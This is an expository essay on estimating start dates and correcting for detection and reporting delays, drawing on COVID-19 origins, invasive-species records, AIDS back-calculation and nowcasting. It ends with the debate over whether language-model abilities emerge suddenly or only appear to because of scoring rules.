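Optimal linear estimation can date a beginning as well as an extinction if the analyst reverses the direction of time. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) did this for 203 countries and territories in *Dating first cases of COVID-19*. The method suits an outbreak better than smooth growth because an outbreak starts with one infected person, so its beginning doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

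They used a public count of cases downloaded in May 2020 for most countries, and an early clinical dataset for China. Because cases reported on the same day might have infected each other, they treated them as one "case day", and used the five to ten earliest case days in each country. Before estimating, they tested whether the first case was so early that it probably did not belong with the rest, as when a traveller falls ill but infects nobody. They removed such cases so that they could date the outbreak that took hold.

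For China, the estimated date of the first case was 17 November 2019, with a 95% limit of 4 October. The median country's estimate was only 4.2 days before its first verified case. These dates refer to reported cases or the start of symptoms, so infection would have come earlier by the incubation period.

Roberts and colleagues compared their estimates with cases that doctors had found by going back to stored samples and records. In France they estimated a first case on 19 January 2020, with a 95% limit of 4 January, but a hospital had treated a patient with COVID-19 on 27 December, eight days before that limit. The patient may have belonged to a chain of infection that died out, in which case the interval was not wrong about the main outbreak, but no one can tell from the case dates alone. In Italy they estimated 20 February when they left out the exceptionally early first case. When they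 included it, the estimate moved to 1 January and the 95% limit to 10 August 2019, so one case out of at most ten widened a narrow interval to several months.

Testing also expanded quickly in early 2020. Roberts and colleagues cite simulations in which the method performed well under changing search effort, but they warn that differences in testing and reporting between countries probably affected their results. In *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence of an epidemic outbreak* (2024), Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues objected that Roberts and colleagues' analysis had used outdated case data. When they repeated it with updated data, both the estimated date and the interval changed substantially.

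In *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) studied the same event using virus genomes. A virus collects mutations at a roughly steady rate as it spreads, so the differences between samples indicate how long ago their most recent common ancestor lived. From 583 genomes collected in China up to April 2020, they dated this ancestor to 9 December 2019 (95% interval 17 November to 20 December).

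That could hardly be the first infection, since doctors had already traced one case to 1 December and newspapers had reported government records of cases from 17 November. Early branches of the virus's family tree can die out before anyone samples them, which makes the common ancestor of the surviving branches later than the start of the outbreak. A collection of genomes, like a collection of fossils, is therefore missing its earliest members.

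To estimate the missing time, Pekar and colleagues simulated epidemics that each began with one person and grew to 1,000 infections. In the median run, 8 days passed between the first infection and the common ancestor of the viruses still circulating at the end. They then combined the simulated delays with possible dates for the real ancestor, and kept only the combinations in which at least one infected person had passed the presymptomatic stage by the date of the earliest known case. If that date was 17 November, the median delay rose to 37 days and the estimated date of the first infection was about 4 November, compared with about 17 November if the earliest known case was on 1 December.

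About 70% of the simulated epidemics died out, typically after a single infection. All these estimates therefore date the first infection in the chain that survived, and other people may have caught the virus from animals earlier.

| Study | Evidence | Earliest case used | Estimated beginning | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | First case days | Early December | 17 November (first case) | Back to 4 October |
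| Pekar and colleagues | Genomes and simulations | 17 November | 4 November (first infection) | Back to 15 October |
| Pekar and colleagues | Genomes and simulations | 1 December | 17 November (first infection) | Back to 24 October |
| Jijón and colleagues | 3,072 cases and simulations | 10 December | 28 November (first infection) | 2 November to 9 December |

Two of the estimates are 17 November, but one dates a case and the other an infection, so they agree less closely than the shared date suggests. The estimated beginning depends heavily on which case is taken as the earliest. In Pekar and colleagues' analysis, moving the earliest case by 14 days moved the estimate by 13 days, even though the genomes stayed the same. In a later revision, they corrected the earliest case dates and removed sequencing errors, and the estimated range became late October to early December.

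Jijón and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on one case by fitting all 3,072 cases with symptoms up to 19 January 2020. Their model simulates infections and detects each one with a fixed probability of 15%, a figure taken from earlier research. A higher probability gives a later estimated beginning, because fewer infections are needed to produce the observed cases. The estimate's accuracy depends on that figure, but the assumption is explicit and others can vary it.

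### Arrival and discovery in one model

Ecologists had earlier separated occurrence from detection in work on species that people carry to new places. *On the pattern of discovery of introduced species* (Costello and Solow, 2003) examined the common claim that species were arriving in the United States at an increasing rate. The claim rested partly on rising numbers of discoveries, but discoveries also depend on how much people search and how far each population has grown since it arrived.

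The rate of discovery can rise even when the rate of arrival is constant. Suppose one new species arrives in a bay each year, starting in year 1, and biologists have a 10% chance each year of finding any given species they have not yet found. Undiscovered species accumulate, so the expected number of discoveries per year rises from 0.10 in year 1 to 0.41 in year 5, 0.65 in year 10 and 0.88 in year 20, then levels off at one. The rate can rise for longer if species also become easier to find as their populations grow, or if biologists search harder. In the model from *A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (2006), constant rates of arrival and success lead to an exponential rise in the record.

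The lag also makes it hard to tell from discoveries when arrivals have stopped. If no species arrived after year 20, about eight earlier arrivals would still be undiscovered, and biologists could expect 0.79 discoveries in year 21, almost as many as the year before.

Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the Rate of Species Introductions from the Discovery Record*, put both processes into one statistical model. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation*, which uses the model as a starting point, writes it as follows. The number of discoveries in year t has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with mean

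λ(t) = the sum, over all arrival years s up to t, of μ(s) × p(s,t)

Here μ(s) is the expected number of species that arrive in year s, and p(s,t) is the probability that biologists first find a species from year s in year t. For them to do so, they must miss it in every year from s to t − 1 and then find it in year t. If π(j) is the chance of finding it in year j, then

p(s,t) = [1 − π(s)] × [1 − π(s+1)] × … × [1 − π(t−1)] × π(t)

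The model resembles multiplying a predicted number of stars by a selection function, except that a species missed one year can still be discovered the next.

Solow and Costello estimated that the rate at which species arrived in the San Francisco estuary rose from 0.3 a year in 1850 to 2.3 in 1995. On this estimate, discoveries increased partly because more species were arriving, not only because of lag and searching.

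The discovery counts alone cannot establish this. If biologists found every species in the year it arrived, setting μ(t) equal to each year's discoveries would fit any record perfectly. Other arrival histories with longer delays would also fit the same record. The model can separate arrival from discovery only because it assumes that arrivals follow a smooth trend and that the chance of discovery follows a formula with a few parameters. A sudden change in searching that the formula doesn't allow for can look like a change in arrivals.

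A refit of the San Francisco data with *alien*, a software package for this model, shows how little the record contributes. The data contain 140 discoveries, 14 of them in the first 37 years and 66 in the last 34. The estimated growth in arrivals is 1.4% a year, which matches the original result, but its standard error is about 130 times as large as the estimate. The standard errors of the three discovery parameters are in the thousands. Standard errors this large may reflect a numerical failure in the fitting as well as weak data, so they give reason to distrust the precision of the split but do not measure it.

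A smaller version of the model gives uncertainties that are easier to interpret. In 1990 the United States began asking ships bound for the Great Lakes to exchange their ballast water at sea, to avoid releasing foreign species into the lakes, and in 1993 it made this compulsory. Discoveries of new species then increased, and some researchers concluded that the policy was not working. In *Evaluating an Invasive Species Policy*, Costello, Drake and Lodge (2007) fitted a model with a constant yearly chance of discovery to 24 species found between 1959 and 2000. They estimated this chance at 66%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 100%, so the average delay before discovery could have been anything from zero to about a century. The interval for the policy's effect ran from a doubling of arrivals to their complete prevention.

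Costello and colleagues then fixed the annual chance of discovery at different values. Their best estimate from the same discoveries was that the policy had cut arrivals by 17% if the chance was 2%, but that arrivals had risen by 14% if it was 50%. The estimated baseline rate of arrival per ship was about 13 times higher at 2% than at 50%.

They recommend measuring the delay between arrival and discovery more precisely and shortening it through better monitoring. Records of native species can also indicate how much searching took place. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* uses first records of about 273,000 native insect species and 262,000 native plant species between 1750 and 2000. Because these species were already present, a surge in their first records more likely reflects increased collecting than an invasion.

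## Reporting delays and the growth rate of epidemics, 1986–2021

Epidemiologists can often measure the delay between an event and its report, whereas biologists can rarely observe how long an introduced species goes unnoticed. Epidemiologists can then use the delay to estimate how many events are still unreported. Several of their methods come from the early years of AIDS. People who caught HIV usually had no symptoms for years, so health departments counted AIDS diagnoses instead of infections. The typical patient developed AIDS about ten years after infection, and the diagnosis could take months more to reach the national register. The AIDS count for 1986 therefore mostly reflected infections from years earlier.

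### Back-calculation

In 1986 Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail proposed *back-calculation*, which estimates past infections from later diagnoses. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, start from the equation

A(t) = the sum, over all times s up to t, of I(s) × f(t − s)

A(t) is the number of diagnoses at time t, I(s) is the number of infections at time s, and f(t − s) is the probability that the disease takes t − s to develop. A comes from the register and f from studies of people with known infection dates, so only I is unknown.

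Suppose a disease appears one year after infection in 10% of people, after two years in 30% and after three years in 60%. Doctors diagnose 10 cases in year 2, 50 in year 3, 160 in year 4 and 320 in year 5. The 10 cases in year 2 must be 10% of the infections from year 1, so 100 people were infected that year. They account for 30 of the 50 diagnoses in year 3. The other 20 are 10% of the infections from year 2, so 200 people were infected in year 2. The same steps give 400 infections in year 3 and 800 in year 4.

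Small chance changes in the number of diagnoses can greatly alter the most recent infection estimates. If chance adds 10 diagnoses in year 4, the estimate for year 3 rises from 400 to 500 and the estimate for year 4 falls from 800 to 500. Infections then seem to have stayed level between the two years when they actually doubled. Infections from year 5 have not yet produced any diagnoses, so the record contains no information about them. Analysts reduce the instability by requiring the infection curve to be smooth or to follow a formula with few parameters, but the recent estimates then depend heavily on that choice.

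The estimates of infections also depend on f. If 20% of people fell ill after one year instead of 10%, the first 10 diagnoses would imply 50 infections, not 100. Carlin and Gelman, commenting on a review of the method, preferred the name "backprojection" because it better conveys that the result is uncertain.

*HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, a report by CDC, the US public health agency, used five analysts' back-calculations from cases diagnosed up to 1989. One analyst, Hay, got a result that implied about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 to 1988. Data from active-duty military personnel indicated many more, so CDC based its projections on an alternative analysis in which Hay assumed 50,000 infections for those three years.

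### Why recorded delays look too short

The delay distribution is itself hard to measure. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, studied records that include people only after a second event, such as a diagnosis. Investigators then look back for the date of the first event, such as infection. People still waiting for the second event are missing, so the delays are right truncated.

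AIDS cases from blood transfusions are a standard example, because investigators could date the infection. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* analyses 295 such patients, all diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected two years before the study ended could enter the data only by developing AIDS within those two years.

The following table shows a hypothetical register at the end of month 3. The number of events doubles every month. Half of the reports arrive in the same month as the event, 30% one month later and 20% two months later.

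| Month of event | Reported in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | not yet known | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | not yet known | not yet known | 200 |

Of the 460 reports in the register, 350 arrived in the same month as the event. An analyst who ignores truncation would conclude that 76% of reports arrive that quickly, when the true share is 50%.

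The correction compares each delay only with others that had the same chance of being seen, as Lynden-Bell's method does for luminosities. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes this as running time backwards, which turns the missing long delays into missing short ones that standard survival methods can handle. In the table, only month 1 is old enough to show a two-month delay, and 80 of its 100 reports arrived within one month. Months 1 and 2 are both old enough to show a one-month delay, and of their 240 reports that arrived within one month, 150, or 62.5%, arrived in the same month. Multiplying 80% by 62.5% gives the correct share of same-month reports, 50%.

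An analyst can instead assume a shape for the delay distribution and use a truncated likelihood, which divides the probability of each delay by the probability that a delay is short enough to be recorded. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, did this for 65 people who had travelled from Wuhan and developed COVID-19 symptoms by 20 January 2020. Without the correction, the estimated mean time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days, and the estimated share of cases taking more than 14 days was 0.06%. The correction raised these estimates to 4.69 days and 0.75%. Data from two other sets of patients, which were less sensitive to truncation, gave very similar corrected distributions.

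No correction can recover the length of delays that exceed the whole observation period. The month-by-month calculation works because no report in the example takes longer than two months. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses 64 cases of lymphoma after treatment with a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, in which the longest observable delay was 529 weeks. Depending on the assumed distribution, the uncorrected mean delay was 135 to 171 weeks and the corrected mean was 193, 567 or 581 weeks. The 95% interval for the 581-week estimate was 264 to 7,528 weeks. The estimated share of all delays shorter than 529 weeks was 60%, 76% or 98%, again depending on the distribution, and the data cannot show which is right because they contain no longer delays.

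### What a delay does to a growth curve

Suppose events happen at a rate I(t) = I₀e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and the doubling time is ln 2/r. Each event produces a report after a delay S, and the distribution of S does not change. Reports that arrive at time t come from events at time t − S, so

reports at time t = E[I₀e^(r(t−S))] = I₀e^(rt) × E[e^(−rS)]

where E is the average over all delays. The last factor does not depend on t. Reports therefore grow at the same rate as events but stay at a constant fraction of the current number. A fixed delay makes a growing effect seem to reach any given level late without changing its apparent growth rate.

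If events grow exponentially at rate r and reporting delays are exponentially distributed with mean m, the number of reports arriving each day is 1/(1 + rm) of the number of events that day. When events double every 30 days, r is 0.0231 per day. With an average delay of 60 days, each day's reports number 1/2.386, or about 42%, of that day's events. Reports reach any given level about 38 days after events do, because growing by a factor of 2.386 takes 1.25 doublings.

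The shift is smaller than the average delay because recent events greatly outnumber older ones, so most of today's reports are quick reports of recent events. The mean delay in today's reports is 1/(r + 1/m), or about 25 days. An analyst who took this for the true average would conclude that reporting was more than twice as fast as it is.

Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, call this *dynamical bias*. The bias reverses when an epidemic shrinks. If events have long been halving every 60 days, there are 3.3 reports for every current event, and the mean delay among those reports is about 195 days, even though the delays have not changed. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the date of the first event and following them forwards, with a correction for truncation. They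 advise against correcting for both truncation and dynamical bias, because this corrects for the missing long delays twice and makes the estimated mean too high.

Many registers count events by the date they happened instead of the date they were reported. At time T, such a register contains only a share G(T − t) of the events from time t, where G(a) is the probability that an event is reported within time a. The table continues the 30-day example.

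| Days before today | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events on that day | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Share reported by today | 86% | 78% | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| Known events from that day | 86 | 155 | 253 | 315 | 0 |
| Reports that arrived on that day | 42 | 84 | 168 | 335 | 670 |

Known events seem to peak 33 days ago and then fall, while the real number doubles every month. Ignoring the last 60 days removes the false peak but not all of the error. Between 120 and 60 days ago, known events rise from 86 to 253, which gives a doubling time of 39 days. Reports counted by arrival date double every 30 days throughout.

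Some events are never recorded. If the share that is recorded stays constant, every count is reduced by the same factor and the growth rate is unchanged. If events grow at a rate r and the recorded share grows at a rate g, recorded events grow as e^(rt) × e^(gt), so their apparent growth rate is r + g. For example, if events double every 30 days and the share doubles every 90 days, recorded events double every 22.5 days. This faster growth is temporary because the share cannot exceed 100%. Starting at 5%, the share would reach 100% after about 13 months, and the apparent doubling time would then lengthen to 30 days. Someone looking only at the recorded events could mistake the end of the improvement in reporting for a slowdown in the epidemic.

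### Nowcasting

*Nowcasting* estimates how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported. The analyst first estimates the distribution of reporting delays, correcting for truncation, and then divides each recent count by the share of events expected to have been reported so far. In the three-month register, the expected shares are 100%, 80% and 50%. Dividing the totals of 100, 160 and 200 by these shares gives 100, 200 and 400 events, which matches the true monthly doubling. Using the uncorrected delays gives 100, 167 and 263, which still understates the growth.

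The analyst must also include the uncertainty in the result. Even if the shares were known exactly, random variation in the number of reports would give the estimate of 400 a 95% range of roughly 360 to 440. The shares are estimated from a few hundred reports, which widens the range to about 330 to 470. For the most recent dates, few or no reports have arrived, so the estimate depends mainly on what the analyst assumes about how the curve continues.

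Health agencies had to do this calculation for AIDS before they could interpret recent trends. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (1990) provided a way to estimate the truncated delays with ordinary regression software and adjust the reported counts. CDC had cases reported up to September 1989 but used only those diagnosed up to June, because it trusted the correction for the last quarter least. The share of cases reported within three months of diagnosis had varied over time, while the shares with longer delays had stayed nearly constant.

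Later methods estimate delays, case counts and transmission in one model. In *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023) treat the number of cases that start on day t and are reported d days later as a Poisson count. Its mean is the expected number of cases on day t multiplied by the probability of a delay of d days. The delays can change over time and differ between weekdays. They compared this model with the usual practice of correcting the counts first and then estimating transmission from them. In simulated outbreaks with long delays, smoothing the counts in a separate step could bias both the counts and the transmission estimates, because the two steps were based on separate assumptions about how the epidemic changed. The joint model avoided this bias, and the methods differed in the same way on data from Swiss COVID-19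 hospital patients.

### COVID-19 cases who left Wuhan

In January 2020, two studies in leading medical journals estimated that COVID-19 cases in Wuhan were doubling every six to seven days. Other studies from about the same time estimated two to three days. Over 20 days, a doubling time of 6.4 days multiplies the number of cases by 9, while a doubling time of 2.3 days multiplies it by more than 400.

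Zhao, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *BETS*, traced much of the difference to how cases entered the data. Many patients in Wuhan could not get tested, so the researchers studied people who had caught the virus there and were diagnosed elsewhere. They collected 1,460 cases from 14 places in and outside mainland China that had published details of every confirmed case, then selected 378 people who had probably caught the virus in Wuhan and had left before the city halted outbound travel on 23 January. BETS is named after the four dates in the model: when a person's exposure in Wuhan began, when it ended, when they caught the virus, and when their symptoms started.

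To enter this sample, a person had to catch the virus in Wuhan, leave before the ban and develop symptoms. If residents left at a steady rate, someone who caught the virus on day t had a chance of leaving in time proportional to L − t, where L is the day of the ban. The number of exported residents who caught the virus on day t is therefore proportional to

e^(rt) × (L − t)

Among residents who left Wuhan before the travel ban, the number infected each day grows more slowly than e^(rt) and eventually falls. With a doubling time of 2.3 days, infections in the whole city would have risen by 82% between four and two days before the ban. Infections among the residents who left would have fallen by 9%, because people infected two days before the ban had half as long to leave as those infected four days before.

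Wu, Leung and Leung had also used exported cases to estimate a doubling time of 6.4 days, published in *The Lancet*. According to Zhao and colleagues, the most likely reason this estimate was so slow is that Wu's team fitted a standard epidemic model without allowing for the travel ban. A rough correction adds 0.1 per day to the growth rate and shortens the doubling time to 3.3 days. Wu's team had also included people whose symptoms began after the ban, when exported cases were bound to decline, and this could explain part of the remaining gap.

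Zhao and colleagues built the selection into the likelihood, as in a truncated sample, and estimated a doubling time of 2.3 days (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 2.5). They also fitted a version that takes each traveller's dates of stay as given, so it needs no assumption about how many people left each day. With this version, they estimated growth from how late in their stay travellers seem to have caught the virus, and got a doubling time of 2.1 days (1.8 to 2.5). The agreement suggests that their assumptions about travel did not produce the high growth estimate. Overton and colleagues, who also allowed for travel, estimated a growth rate of 0.25 per day, or a doubling time of 2.8 days.

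Zhao and colleagues also point out that confirmed cases in Italy, Spain and the United States later grew more than 100-fold in the 20 days after the first 100 cases, a doubling time of about three days. Case counts alone are weak support because expanding testing could have added to their growth. Deaths, which depend less on testing, also grew more than 100-fold in the 20 days after the first ten deaths.

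Right truncation affected a different quantity, the time from infection to symptoms. Using only cases confirmed by 31 January, Zhao and colleagues estimated a median of 3.5 days when they ignored truncation and 4.8 days, with an interval of 3.0 to 6.0, when they corrected for it. The full data gave 4.6 days. Two of three earlier studies had not corrected for truncation, and the third had tried to, using a formula that Zhao and colleagues could not derive from their own model. All three had also assumed that people were equally likely to catch the virus on any day of their stay. In a growing epidemic most people catch it near the end, so this assumption makes the delay look too long. On the full data, it raised the median to 9.2 days. Because the two errors nearly cancelled, the earlier studies published plausible medians.

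The BETS estimates assume that travel was unrelated to infection and illness. If people cancelled trips because they felt ill, the travellers would not represent Wuhan's population. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their estimate of the growth rate would be too high if health agencies had been more likely to miss patients whose symptoms began early.

### What breaks a nowcast

A change in delays can look like a change in the number of events. In the three-month register, 200 reports for month 3 mean 400 events if half of all reports arrive in the same month as the event. If the office has just cleared its backlog and now reports every event immediately, the same 200 reports mean 200 events, and growth has stopped. The register looks the same in both cases at the end of month 3, so the analyst has to wait for late reports or ask the office whether its procedures have changed.

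From 1987, new drugs and better care lengthened the delay between HIV infection and AIDS. This reduced the number of AIDS diagnoses, so back-calculation with the old delays would have underestimated past infections. Brookmeyer extended the method to let the delays lengthen from July 1987. He assumed from clinical trials that therapy cut the risk of progression by 65%, and his model fit the recent diagnoses well if 10% of infected people in the early stage and 50% in the later stage had started treatment. A fall in infections some years earlier would also have reduced diagnoses, so a good fit could not prove that treatment was the cause.

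Nowcasting accounts for cases that are reported late, but not for cases that are never reported. CDC estimated that its AIDS register would capture 75% of severe HIV-related illness, and multiplied its estimates of people living with HIV by 1.33 to include the rest. The 75% could not be estimated from the register alone, and came from comparing the register with death certificates.

CDC assumed that this share had been roughly constant, although its own figures suggested a rise. The register captured at least two thirds of HIV-related deaths among men aged 25 to 44 in 1985 and 1986, and about three quarters in 1987. If both figures were exact, the rise would have added about 8% a year to the apparent growth. Part of the rise may have come from the wider definition of AIDS that CDC introduced in 1987. About 15% of the cases diagnosed in the most recent year met only the new definition, which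 made that year's count 18% higher than it would have been under the old one.

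## Whether language models gain abilities suddenly, 2022–2026

The CDC's wider definition of AIDS raised the count of diagnoses without any change in the epidemic. Similarly, the way testers score language models may be why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models grow. Researchers have argued over this since 2022.

A language model predicts the next *token* of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its size is its number of *parameters*, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers measure the amount of computation used in training by counting arithmetic operations. As they train larger models for longer, the average error in predicting text falls smoothly across a more than ten-millionfold range of scale, but scores on particular tasks can follow a very different pattern.

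*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA model families scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at 10²³ (68 billion parameters). According to a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues identified 137 emergent abilities.

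If these jumps are real and not a result of the scoring, a larger model could acquire a dangerous ability with no sign of it in earlier models. Otherwise, earlier models showed signs of the ability that the tests did not detect.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps result from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has L parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right with probability p. If the parts are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for L = 10 and the chance that the model gets no answers right on a 100-question test.

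| Chance that each part is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten parts are right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| Chance of no success in 100 questions | 91% | 55% | 6% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The chance of getting each part of the task right less than doubles, from 50% to 95%, while the score rises about 600-fold. A reader who sees only the three models' scores, 0.1%, 11% and 60%, would conclude that the first model can't do the task and the third can.

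Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the effect of size with a power law. With N for the number of parameters and positive constants c and a, it becomes

p = e^(−(c/N)^a)

Raising p to the power L multiplies the exponent by L, which has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). A model must therefore be L^(1/a) times as large to reach a given score on the whole answer as on a single part. If a is 0.5, an answer with ten parts requires a model 100 times as large. All-or-nothing scoring raises the detection threshold, so an ability is first detected in a larger model.

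The formula also shows why the improvement looks sudden. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the ten-part curve has exactly the same shape as the one-part curve but is shifted to the right. The models in a study may therefore cover only the upper end of the one-part curve, where improvement is gentle, while they cover the flat beginning and steep middle of the ten-part curve.

Independence is a simplification. If a model tends to get either all of an answer right or most of it wrong, it will get whole answers right more often than p^L.

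### What a score of zero leaves open

Small tests can also make gradual growth look like a jump. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and a tester may record that zero as an absence of the ability.

A zero does set an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

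p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n failures would have had less than a 5% chance. No success in 100 questions therefore leaves a rate of up to about 3% possible, and no success in 1,000 leaves up to 0.3%. The rule assumes that the questions are a random sample of the task and that success on one doesn't depend on success on another.

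For the ten-part answers, the limit is weak because a whole-answer rate of 3% corresponds to a 70% chance of getting each part right. A model that gets most of the parts right could therefore score zero on 100 questions. A tester needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model with a true rate of 0.1%. If testers record "below 3%" instead of zero, an analyst can treat the result as censored data and use it in a likelihood like Tobin's.

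Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because a model can guess. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and on 100 questions the score will usually fall between about 17% and 33%. A model with a small real ability can easily score in the same range, so the test may not detect that ability.

### Changing the score and enlarging the test

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, including its later InstructGPT versions, because anyone could send questions to those models. Only four sizes were available, and the largest, at 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next. Even a gradual rise in performance within that gap would look like a jump at the largest model.

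The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only completely correct answers, performance rose suddenly with model size for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this score, performance improved steadily with size. In a second experiment, they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated more questions. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

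For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of 39 scoring methods. In a list that Wei had marked by hand, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under just two methods, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole output matches the correct answer. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if these two methods are widely used, since most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps are missing under the other scores.

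Multiple-choice questions have only one part, so p^L cannot explain jumps there, and the cause would have to be the sharp cutoff. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no point to a full point. For the average score to jump, many questions must cross the cutoff at about the same model size. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under this score and rescored them with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

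They also created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly at some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on one image at a time, but abruptly when they had to get several images right together. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this caused any particular jump in a language model.

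A jump could also appear by chance in BIG-Bench because there are so many results to look through. Its 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations, though the paper's figure is about a million.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously attributes some of the jumps to the analysis and states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

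Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer improved even at sizes where the ordinary scores stayed flat. But this did not show at what size the ordinary scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that scores jumped on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to score.

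### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues objected in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) that a smoother score measures something different. Someone who wants working code cares whether it runs, and a falling edit distance doesn't show when it will. Hu and Liu's team kept the all-or-nothing score and measured low success rates directly.

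Their method, *PassUntil*, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in each answer, until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The expected number of attempts is r/p, where p is the true success rate, so weaker abilities take more attempts to measure. With r = 2 and a true rate of 0.1%, the method needs about 2,000. Hu and colleagues usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be up to 0.003% after 100,000 failures.

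With so few successes, each estimate is rough. When r = 2 and the success rate is low, r/K averages about twice the true rate, because a success that comes early by chance raises the estimate far more than a late one lowers it. This factor is nearly the same at all low rates, so it has little effect on estimated growth, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K removes the bias. When r = 1, the error is larger and changes with the rate.

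Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. They fitted a curve of the same form as Schaeffer's to the models up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest model. They did this for each test's average and again for each question separately, since easy questions reach 100% while hard ones are still near zero.

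| Test | Measured rate | Predicted from the test average | Predicted question by question | Error of the question-by-question prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | 0.3112% | +19% |

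The four errors together give a fairer idea of the method's accuracy than the best-known one, 0.05%. The film test matters most for this dispute because earlier researchers had cited it as an example of a sudden ability. The prediction for that test was 19% too high, which is still a good estimate of a rate that an ordinary test would probably have recorded as zero. However, the extrapolation was short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

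Eight other tasks tested whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose smoothly but at an increasing pace, faster than the curve predicts. Hu and colleagues call this *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers could not classify the growth. Each task had only 20 questions.

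Multi-step answers do not explain the acceleration. If every step follows the power law but some steps improve faster than others, the easy steps drive early progress and the hardest step limits later progress, so growth slows relative to the law. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a mechanism which starts out worse but improves faster takes over as models grow. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data well, but they fitted it after seeing the results and describe their check of the hypothesis as superficial.

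An ability can therefore grow without a jump and still surprise a forecaster. Someone who measured the smallest models perfectly and extended the power law would have underestimated the larger ones. PassUntil also works only where guessing almost never succeeds, so it cannot resolve the jumps in multiple-choice tests.

### A threshold in training loss

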